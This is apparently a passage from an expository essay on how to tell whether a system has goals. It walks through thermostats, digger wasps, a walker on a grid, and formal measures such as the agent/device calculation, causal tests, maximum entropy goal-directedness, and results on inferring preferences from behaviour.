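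In McCarthy's candle example, knowing only the thermostat's goal leads to a wrong prediction, and attributing a false belief to the thermostat corrects it. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 °C, the room is at 15 °C, and the candle warms the sensor to 23 °C. From the goal alone, we would predict that the heat is on, but it is off because the sensor is above the 21 °C limit. In goal-based terms, it is off because the thermostat believes the room is at 23 °C.

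Bennett's account of goals also has to include what a system takes to be true. He points out that no animal always does what would achieve its goal. If an experimenter secretly decides to feed an animal only when it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession, the animal won't do so unless it can find out about the rule. Bennett therefore proposes that an animal does what will achieve its goal when it has information that doing so will work.

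But only someone who knows where the sensor is can attribute the right belief to the thermostat. Someone who thinks the sensor is on the opposite wall will assume the thermostat correctly believes the room is cold, and will predict heat. A purely goal-based description doesn't show which person is right, so we can leave out most of the mechanism but not the sensor's location.

If the candle keeps burning, we also have to know the switching limits. Suppose the candle keeps the sensor 8 °C warmer than the room, and the room loses 1 °C an hour with the heat off. After four hours, the room is at 11 °C and the sensor is at 19 °C, so the heat comes on. It goes off when the room reaches 13 °C and the sensor reaches 21 °C. The thermostat then keeps the room between 11 °C and 13 °C as long as the candle burns.

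Someone who had attributed to the thermostat only the belief that the room is at 23 °C would not have predicted this. They would have to update that belief as the room cooled, using the temperature difference between the sensor and the room. They could instead say that the thermostat's goal is to keep its sensor at about 20 °C, which requires no false belief. Both corrections require the same knowledge about the candle and the sensor.

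### The digger wasp

Cognitive scientists often use the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until somebody disturbs it. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She goes inside, as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the popular version of the story, if somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She does this every time somebody moves the cricket, on one occasion forty times.

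If the story is true, a simple rule predicts the wasp better than her apparent goal does. If she wanted the cricket in the burrow, we would expect her to skip the inspection eventually. The rule that she goes inside alone when she has brought the cricket to the entrance predicts all forty repetitions. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

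In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published his observations in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and each time she went into her burrow alone to inspect it again. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony of the same species, the first wasp he tested dragged her cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, he again found wasps that never stopped repeating the inspection.

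The second result disappeared as the story spread. Wooldridge, the engineer whose 1963 book became the usual source, seems to have taken the story from *The Science of Life*, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph reports that when the Peckhams, who also studied insects, tried the experiment on an American *Sphex*, the wasp eventually pulled her prey straight in. Wooldridge left this out. Keijzer concludes that the evidence was equivocal from the start, and that many digger wasps in later tests also stopped inspecting after a few trials.

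These results count against the rigid rule as a description of digger wasps in general, but they don't show that a wasp understands what the inspection is for. A response that weakens with repetition would also stop after a few trials. Endless repetition doesn't prove that she has no goal, either. Something could enter the burrow while she is fetching the cricket, and Keijzer notes that repeating the visit sometimes makes practical sense. Fabre's observations support predicting that a wasp from an unfamiliar colony will repeat the inspection once or twice, but they don't support a prediction about what she will do after that.

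### Choosing a description

| Situation | Description that serves better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bubble rises under an inverted jar | Mechanistic | One simple rule covers open water and the jar |
| A frog swims up under an inverted jar | Goal-based | It tries other routes when the first one fails |
| A self-driving car sets out from an unknown street | Goal-based | The starting point makes no difference to where it arrives |
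| A dog buries a bone | Goal-based | Nobody can keep track of everything in its brain |
| A torpedo follows a ship that keeps turning | Goal-based | It corrects its course as the target moves |
| A frog jumps after a snake begins its strike | Mechanistic | The snake cannot correct the movement in time |
| A machine swings ever more widely around its target | Mechanistic | The size of each correction determines whether it arrives |
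| An engineer has to build or alter a system | Mechanistic, with the goal as the specification | Different parts and procedures can serve the same goal |
| A candle warms a thermostat's sensor | Mechanistic, or goal-based with a false belief | The goal alone gives the wrong prediction, and choosing the right belief requires knowing where the sensor sits |
| Somebody keeps moving a digger wasp's cricket | Mechanistic for the first repetition or two, then neither reliably | Some wasps keep repeating the inspection and others stop |

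## Calculating which description predicts better

For a torpedo or an air bubble, we can usually tell without calculating which description predicts better. For less obvious systems, we can turn each description into a rule that assigns a probability to everything the system might do next, then check which rule gave the higher probability to what the system did.

### A walker and a cup

Bits are a convenient unit for the result. If a rule gives probability p to an event that happens, the event adds log₂(1/p) bits to the rule's total. An event given a probability of 1 adds nothing, one given 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one given 1/4 adds 2 bits, so bad predictions raise the total. Stating the rule also adds bits, since otherwise an observer could always get the lowest total by writing a rule that lists everything that happened. Picking one rule out of four adds 2 bits, and picking one out of sixteen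 adds 4.

The minimum description length principle, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarizes, is to choose the explanation that minimizes the combined length of the explanation itself and the data encoded with its help. Dennett added the same two lengths when he described a picture by a rule and a list of exceptions.

Suppose a man walks across a floor divided into cells, moving one cell north, south, east or west at a time. He goes six cells east and reaches a cup. We could describe him mechanistically, as always going east, or by his goal, as going to the cup. "Always east" takes 2 bits to state, because it picks one of four directions. "Go to the cup" takes 4 bits, because the cup could be in any of 16 cells.

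Suppose each description gives a probability of 0.9 to the move it predicts and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. Encoding a predicted move then takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and encoding any other move takes log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. Both descriptions predict all six moves correctly, so they tie on the moves, and "always east" is better because it takes fewer bits to state.

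With walls added, the only shortest route to the cup is two cells up, six east and two down. The man takes it, so "always east" fails to predict four of his ten moves.

| | "Always east" | "Go to the cup" |
|---|---|---|
| **Open floor:** stating the description | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Six expected moves | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | **2.9** | **4.9** |
| **With walls:** stating the description | 2 bits | 4 bits |
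| Expected moves | 0.9 (six moves) | 1.5 (ten moves) |
| Unexpected moves | 19.6 (four moves) | 0 |
| Total | **22.5** | **5.5** |

If we start by treating the two descriptions as equally likely, each bit of difference doubles the odds. On the open floor, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "always east", while with the walls they are about 130,000 to 1 in favour of the cup.

"Two up, six east, two down" is a better mechanistic description of the second walk than "always east". If each of the three parts takes 2 bits for the direction and 3 bits for a length of up to eight cells, the whole description takes at least 16.5 bits, including the moves. That is still 11 bits more than the goal-based description, and the mechanistic description will predict badly if somebody moves the walls.

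The 5.5 bits don't include the computation needed to find the route. To predict the man's moves from his goal, we have to find the shortest way around the walls, whereas "always east" gives the next move immediately. This omission matters little for a floor with a few walls, but a lot for a chess program, whose goal takes three words to state and whose best move may take a great deal of calculation to find.

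### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used this kind of comparison to calculate the probability that a system is an agent. They call a system a device when an observer describes it directly, by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an agent when an observer describes it by what it is trying to maximize. The calculation has four steps:

1. The observer lists possible devices. Each one is a rule that gives a probability to every possible next action, given what has happened so far. The observer gives each device a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
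2. For each device d, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the actions the system took, which gives the probability of the whole path. The weighted average of these is D = Σ w(d) × P(path | d).
3. The observer does the same for a list of possible goals. For each goal g, the observer works out the best actions in each position and assumes that an agent with this goal usually takes one of them. The weighted average is G = Σ w(g) × P(path | g).
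4. The observer starts with even odds that the system is an agent or a device, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(agent | path) = G / (G + D).

Such a weighted average is called a mixture. It lets the observer judge whether a system has a goal without first knowing which goal it has. Including wrong goals in the list does little harm. If the right goal has a weight of 1/16, the mixture gives the path at least 1/16 of the probability that this goal gives it, and so costs at most 4 bits more. The 4 bits for stating the cup's position are this same cost. (To keep the arithmetic short, the walker example uses only one model of each kind instead of the full mixtures.)

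With these weights, Sutton's engineer and home-owner can also disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose the walker is a robot, and the engineer who programmed it knows that its program is "two up, six east, two down". She can give that device a weight of 1, so stating it takes no bits and describing the walk takes 1.5 bits in total, compared with 5.5 bits for the goal-based description. For somebody who has never seen the program, the mechanistic description takes at least 16.5 bits, so the goal-based one is better. The totals differ because the engineer knows more, and each of them can check the other's arithmetic, as the relative reading of Sutton would suggest.

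### Balloons in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the calculation in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They moved a triangle around the grid themselves and calculated whether its path looked more like an agent's or a device's.

Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, and the calculation averaged over how often it might make a wrong move. Each possible device reacted only to its last move and the cell ahead, which could be empty or contain a wall or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The calculation used counts of how often the triangle made each move in each situation, which avoided going through the rules one by one.

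The published costs use natural logarithms. In bits, they are as follows:

| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 |
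| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

In another trial, the triangle followed the walls. The device description won by a wide margin, although the published figures disagree about how wide.

Guessing each move at random takes 2 bits a step, or 50 bits for the 25 steps in circles, so describing the circles by a goal was worse than guessing. For the random path, guessing would have taken 200 bits, and both descriptions were worse than that. The formula still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, because it allows only the two answers. Someone who saw only that percentage could think the device description worked well.

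The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon counted as an agent despite its detours. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence that the balloon was the triangle's goal.

When the triangle turned towards the green balloon, the result depended on which agents were on the list. If an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, describing the path took 132.9 bits, and the triangle looked like a device. It looked like an agent only after the researchers allowed for a change of goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. When the goal never changes, this allowance adds at most 6 bits after 63 steps.

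In the experiments, the calculation gave sensible answers for simple paths that the researchers chose as illustrations. The researchers did not compare its answers with people's judgements, and Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that they tested it only in small grids.

### Charging for the planning

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, since it could get there in many ways, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because its switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. For the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanistic description would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to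 win at Go" is very short.

The last comparison depends heavily on the effort that the count leaves out, since few people could use the goal to predict AlphaGo's next move. Orseau and colleagues treat the problem more generally by considering a list of devices that includes every possible computer program. They give longer programs less weight, much as Legg and Hutter weighted environments.

One device on this list is a program that finds the shortest route to the cup and follows it. Describing this program takes as many bits as stating the goal, plus the length of the route-finding procedure. If that procedure takes 200 bits, the goal-based description can never be more than 200 bits better, however many walks the observer watches.

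The observer could also give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This would penalize a device for planning its route but not an agent, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest a possible correction, which is to double the number of bits counted for stating a goal. With the walls, this would raise the total for "go to the cup" from 5.5 to 9.5 bits, still far below 22.5. But the number of added bits depends on how long the goal is to state, not on how much planning it requires. Winning at Go is about as short to state as reaching a cup, so the correction would add about as few bits.

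### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the agent and device calculation for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as possible, but it isn't trying to. The paper also objects that the calculation can't tell us much about very simple choices. If a system chooses once between left and right, guessing has a penalty of only 1 bit, so a description that takes more than 1 bit to state can't save more bits than it uses.

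They instead test whether a system is an agent by asking whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock in a narrow pipe would sit the same way in a wider one. But a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

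0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Going left now gives it the 70% chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the new ice will switch to going left, while a mouse that simply goes right will carry on as before.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. For example, the experimenter could put the mouse on the new ice many times until its behaviour settles. If the ice changes only once and without warning, even a mouse that wants the cheese will go the wrong way.

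Two further changes show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse should also stop responding to where the cheese is, because its choice can't affect whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned these experiments into a procedure and proved that it correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a system under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available action, which real mice don't do.

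To apply the test to a thermostat, we can replace the heater with a cooler that runs on the same signal. When the room falls to 19 °C, the thermostat switches the cooler on. The room gets colder and never reaches 21 °C, so the cooler never stops. Someone who predicted from the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C would wrongly expect the thermostat to reverse its rule, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent.

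A thermostat runs the heater for longer when somebody opens a window, but it follows the same rule as before. The test requires the rule itself to change. A controller that learns from experience how the room responds to its signals could pass, because it could reverse its rule if "on" began to make the room colder.

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They conclude that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. This fits the earlier suggestion that a thermostat has a function rather than a goal of its own.

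The procedure can go wrong when two agents want the same thing. If a robot helps a person and both act for the sake of the person's preferences, the procedure treats them as a single agent. (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies causal models of this kind to groups.)

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how much a given goal improves predictions of what a system does, compared with guessing at random. The agent and device calculation and the causal test are instead used to judge whether a system is an agent.

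Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. For every level of success at the goal, the observer takes the most unpredictable policy that achieves it, and so assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. These policies form a family with one adjustable number, β. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the better options become more and more likely. The observer uses whichever value of β predicts the system best. In bits, the measure is

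MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log₂ q_β(choice) − log₂(1/n) ) ],

where q_β(choice) is the predicted probability of the choice the system made, n is the number of options it had, the sum runs over all its choices, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees which of two paths leads to cheese and takes that path a fraction a of the time. If the observer predicts the cheese path with probability q, the expression in the brackets averages

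a × log₂ q + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − q) + 1.

This is largest when q equals a. For a mouse that takes the cheese path 90% of the time, the maximum is 0.9 × (−0.152) + 0.1 × (−3.322) + 1, or about 0.53 bits. Predicting the cheese path with a probability of 99% would lower the result to 0.32 bits, because the mouse's occasional mistakes would reduce the average so much.

| How often the mouse takes the cheese path | MEG |
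|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the cheese predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an observer could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score grows with the number of choices, so a mouse that chooses correctly ten times in a row could score 10 bits. Doubling all the rewards does not change the score. If the system cannot affect the goal, the score is zero.

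When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score of any goal in a chosen set. The goal with that score may be only a means to what the system is really after. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's outcome. The causal test can sometimes distinguish the means from the end by breaking the link between them.

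### The windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top squares in between are a cliff. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the system up one square. The system gets 10 points on the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

They calculated one score for the true reward and another for the best-fitting reward found with a small neural network. In one experiment, they replaced some of the system's best moves with random ones. When one move in ten was random, the true reward scored 2.4 and the network's reward scored 26.1. These scores use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. When five in ten were random, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9, and when nine in ten were random, both were close to zero.

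Both scores fell as the behaviour became more random, as they should, but the true reward predicted the behaviour much worse than the network's reward did. One likely reason is that the measure assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas random moves can take the system over the cliff as easily as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that the observer has identified the right goal but is wrong about how the system makes mistakes.

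In the other experiment, the system always made the best moves and the researchers made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| Number of goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well at a task, success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The score for the true reward mostly fell as the number of goal squares grew, although it rose slightly with the fourth. The score for the network's reward stayed high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicts its route better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the network's reward scored lower than the true reward, presumably because the network's search had not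 found the best fit.

### What the observer has to supply

| Method | What the observer supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Candidate goals, a set of mechanistic models, weights for both, and a model of the surroundings | The probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | A choice of variables, and a way to change how they affect one another | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |
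| MacDermott and colleagues | Candidate goals or the variables they concern, and a way to try other policies in the same surroundings | How much better than chance the goal predicts, in bits |

Sutton's definition requires comparing a goal with mechanisms, and only the agent and device calculation does this. MEG compares a goal with chance. When the man crosses the open floor, the goal of reaching the cup in six moves has the maximum MEG of 12 bits, 2 for each move. The mechanistic description "always east" predicts the same moves and is shorter, but MEG doesn't take it into account. A high MEG therefore shows that a goal-based description is useful, but not that it is more useful than a mechanistic one. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks whether a system's workings are consistent with solving a decision problem, without comparing predictions.

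The result of the causal test depends on which variables the observer includes. In one common design for learning programs, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, which the actor uses as advice. If the variables include this advice, the test finds two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the advice and a critic whose goal is to make it accurate. Kenton and colleagues also describe the same program using fewer variables, with only one agent, and accept both descriptions as accurate. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test can find or miss an agent depending on whether the observer also includes the rules that govern the variables as variables.

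*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency requires choices like these. The observer must decide where the system ends, which variables to use in judging whether it causes its own actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no such measure is objective.

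The observer also has to decide what the system can perceive. A thermostat with a candle beside it will have a lower MEG for keeping the room at 20 °C than for keeping its sensor at that temperature. For language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accounts for this by judging behaviour against the agent's beliefs as well as the facts.

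## Why almost any behaviour fits some goal

An observer has to propose a goal before calculating how well it predicts a system. If the observer may propose any goal, almost any behaviour will fit one. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a rock, a broken thermostat and a reward function that never gives a reward.

### Three goals that fit too easily

When a rock rolls down a hill, someone could say that it wants to roll down. Its behaviour fits that goal, but it also fits the goal of convincing every observer that it is a rock.

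If a broken thermostat always outputs a setting of 20 °C, we can say its goal is to set the temperature to 20 °C, and it never fails at that goal. A working thermostat whose owner has chosen 20 °C gives the same output all winter, so a record of the output wouldn't show which thermostat was broken.

The third case comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to work out a reward function from behaviour. A behaviour is optimal for a reward function if no other behaviour earns a higher total. If the function gives 0 for every outcome, all behaviours earn 0, so all of them are optimal, including a chess champion's play, a beginner's play and a machine's random moves.

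The zero reward fits any behaviour, so it can't predict which one will occur. An observer could also write a reward function that gives one point for whatever the system actually does and nothing for anything else. This predicts every move, but only because the observer has copied the behaviour into the goal. The rock's goal does predict how the rock moves, but gravity predicts this at least as well. None of these goals passes Sutton's test, because none is more useful than a mechanistic description.

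Two sensible goals can also fit the same behaviour. A mouse that always runs to the corner where the cheese lies may want the cheese or the corner. Moving the cheese would show which it wants, provided the mouse is good at getting what it wants. If it often makes mistakes, it might run to the old corner because it wants the corner, or because it wants the cheese and went the wrong way.

### Telling goals from errors

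Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and blunders. The policy π that we observe is the result of both:

p(R) = π.

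Suppose a man turns off his alarm every weekday, goes back to sleep and misses his train. He may want to catch the train but give in to the warmth of the bed. He may care more about sleep than about the train, in which case he is getting what he wants. He may even want to miss it.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. So even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation, we could attribute any goal to them by adding a suitable account of their errors.

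Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies the combination. Three degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour without explaining it, are among the simplest by this measure.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the man |
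|---|---|---|
| Follows his actual policy, whatever the reward | Always 0 | He wants nothing, and sleeps in because that is what he does |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do anything but what he does, and always makes a mistake |

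Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy takes 1,000,000 bits. Every correct combination of planner and reward produces this policy once we apply the planner to the reward. If that step takes 20 bits, no combination can be shorter than 999,980 bits, since otherwise it would give us a shorter program for the policy. If building a degenerate solution from the policy takes 50 bits, that solution needs at most 1,000,050 bits. It is therefore within 70 bits of the shortest combination possible. (The figures are invented, but the argument works whenever both steps are short.)

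Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we change the sign of every number in a reward function and reverse the planner so that it seeks what it used to avoid, the policy stays the same and the description of planner and reward grows by only a few bits. "He wants to catch the train and is bad at it" and "he wants to miss the train and is good at it" can therefore be about equally simple. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish a mouse that always finds the cheese from one that always avoids it, because they want it to show how unlikely the performance is to be accidental.

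Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for programming languages that can express the basic steps briefly. They argued, but did not prove, that the account people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In an experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need to include many such details. It would also depend on who was judging, since people's views of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which they are asked questions.

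These details do not show that the reasonable account is longer than the degenerate ones, because the degenerate accounts contain the whole policy, which already reflects every bias. If the shortest program for the man's behaviour combines his real goals with his real biases, the reasonable account may be the simplest. If this trick worked, it would also work in physics, where someone could replace the laws of nature with the single law that whatever happens, happens.

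Even so, the reasonable account might be only a few bits shorter than the reversed one, and translating both into another programming language could remove that advantage. Simplicity may therefore favour the right account, but it is not guaranteed to.

All of these combinations predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to predict what the man will do can ignore the problem. It matters to a friend who wants to help, because the friend should wake him if he wants to catch the train but leave him alone if he wants to sleep.

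People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not get from observation alone. The calculation for the man walking to the cup also relied on such an assumption, namely that he makes the best move nine times in ten.

### Looking inside

Knowing how a person decides could help identify their goal when their behaviour fits more than one. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been playing as if he holds that hand. She calls, which means paying to compare hands. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win.

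One program for Alice calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confidence and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call in this case, but the first looks like an attempt to win and the second like an attempt to lose. We can conclude this only if the parts of each program that seem to represent the cards or Bob's behaviour really do. This is harder to check in a human brain, because nobody has labelled its parts.

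Biehl and Virgo propose a way to check such readings in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see all the relevant facts and has to infer them from clues. The observer has to know how the system's inputs change its internal state and which output each state produces. The check then has three steps:

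1. The observer chooses a decision problem and assigns a belief about its hidden facts to each internal state of the system.
2. The observer checks that each input changes the belief as Bayes' rule requires.
3. The observer checks that each output is the best action in that problem, given the belief.

A machine has a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one when the machine receives "heads" and goes down by one when it receives "tails". The machine displays "A" if the counter is at zero or above, and "B" otherwise. We could say that the machine is trying to name which of two equally likely coins somebody is tossing, and that it believes coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. Each head should then multiply the odds in favour of coin A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail should divide them by 4. A counter at 2 therefore represents odds of 16 to 1, or a belief of about 94% that the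 coin is A. The display always names a coin at least as likely as the other, so this interpretation passes both checks.

Other interpretations also fit the machine's behaviour. If the machine believes that the coins land heads 70% and 30% of the time, a counter at 2 represents a belief of about 84%. Or the machine may be trying to name the *wrong* coin while believing that A usually lands tails. After two heads, it would think that the coin is probably B, so it would display "A" in order to be wrong.

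The check also allows an interpretation that merely copies the machine. We could say that the machine believes in a hidden counter that always matches its own, and that it gets a point for displaying what it does display. This belief never conflicts with Bayes' rule, and no other display would earn more points.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but they don't have to be correct. The coins need not exist, because the hidden facts and the rewards are part of the observer's interpretation. An observer can therefore describe a system as reasoning well from false beliefs, like the thermostat with a candle beside it. But this also means that an observer can't rule out an interpretation by examining the system's actual surroundings. The check does exclude systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately, and applying it to an animal would require complete knowledge of the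 animal's brain, which nobody has.

### Readings based on behaviour alone

Two later papers ignore a system's internal states and consider only how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* explains the ideas for cognitive scientists, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proofs. Both papers describe a system's beliefs and goal together as an imagined environment, called a teleo-environment. This environment determines what the system would sense after each action, and at each step it may produce a "success" that the system cannot see. A teleo-environment is a permissible interpretation of the system if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of producing at least one success in it.

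Every system has a permissible reading as pursuing a goal, though the reading may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, all behaviours are equally good, as they are when the reward is always zero.

McGregor and colleagues also proved that a reading can single out a system's behaviour as the only best one exactly when the system never acts at random. For such a system, the reading can include the belief that success becomes impossible forever as soon as the system departs from what it actually does. Under this reading, the broken thermostat believes that any setting other than 20 °C leads to permanent failure. If a system chooses at random, its behaviour cannot be the only best one, because each of the choices it mixes must be just as good on its own.

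The result about random behaviour can change if the system has limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always leaves when he reaches an exit, he takes the first one, and if he never leaves, he misses both. Leaving with a probability of one half at each exit gives him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of taking the second, which is the best he can do.

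The papers also show how to update an interpretation of a system as it acts and senses. The observer has to assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. Suppose a system cannot tell whether it is in place X, which it reaches only by succeeding, or place Y, which it reaches only by failing. Succeeding again in X would require action A, while succeeding in Y would require action B. The system should choose B even if it is in X 90% of the time, because in X it already has the one success it needs. An observer who didn't assume that the system had yet to succeed could wrongly conclude that it believed it was in Y.

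More than one imagined environment fits any given system, and these environments can be of very different kinds. In standard decision theory, by contrast, once we know someone's preferences between all the options, the different ways of representing them with numbers are related by fairly simple transformations. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls its result, "in a sense", a "no-go theorem" for finding agents by their behaviour, because every system without randomness is the best possible agent in some environment.

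The calculation by Orseau and colleagues may still work, because it considers only a weighted list of goals. An environment in which any setting except 20 °C leads to ruin might not be on the list, or might have very little weight. But the result shows how much the calculation depends on the list and the weights. McGregor and colleagues do not yet have a way to rank permissible readings, though they suspect the limits on a system's memory and computing power might provide one.

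### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must settle more than a system's goal to decide whether it has agency, which they describe as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. The definition they use sets four necessary conditions, each requiring a commitment from the observer. They call these four commitments a reference frame.

- **Boundary:** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
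- **Source of action:** The system has to originate what it does. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not seem to act. How we classify less obvious cases depends on which causes we include in our description.
- **Goal:** The observer needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones like the rock's. Dennett's principle was usefulness.
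- **Adaptation:** A thermostat adapts if switching the heat on and off counts as a change in behaviour, but not if the switching rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues argue for their claim philosophically. They leave to later work a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof that agency depends on one.

Of the four cases Abel and colleagues give, those about goals and adaptation are more convincing than the one about the boundary, because two observers can disagree about goals or adaptation while considering the same thermostat. Moving the boundary changes which object they are talking about. A man weighs more with his stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

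Abel and colleagues also call the choice of a commitment "arbitrary", but their examples show only that different plausible frames can give different answers. Some frames could still be better than others. They leave open how an observer should choose a frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle.

### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard raise more specific objections, mostly to MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so we cannot tell whether the mouse is searching or wandering. A similar problem arises if we replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese, because the stone can't move and so can't do better or worse. In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

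The stone scores zero because it cannot affect the goal. Whether the same rule deals with the black hole depends on how the observer models the mouse's choices. The rule only partly deals with the empty maze because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. The score is therefore no evidence of whether the mouse wants cheese, which an experimenter could test by adding some to the maze.

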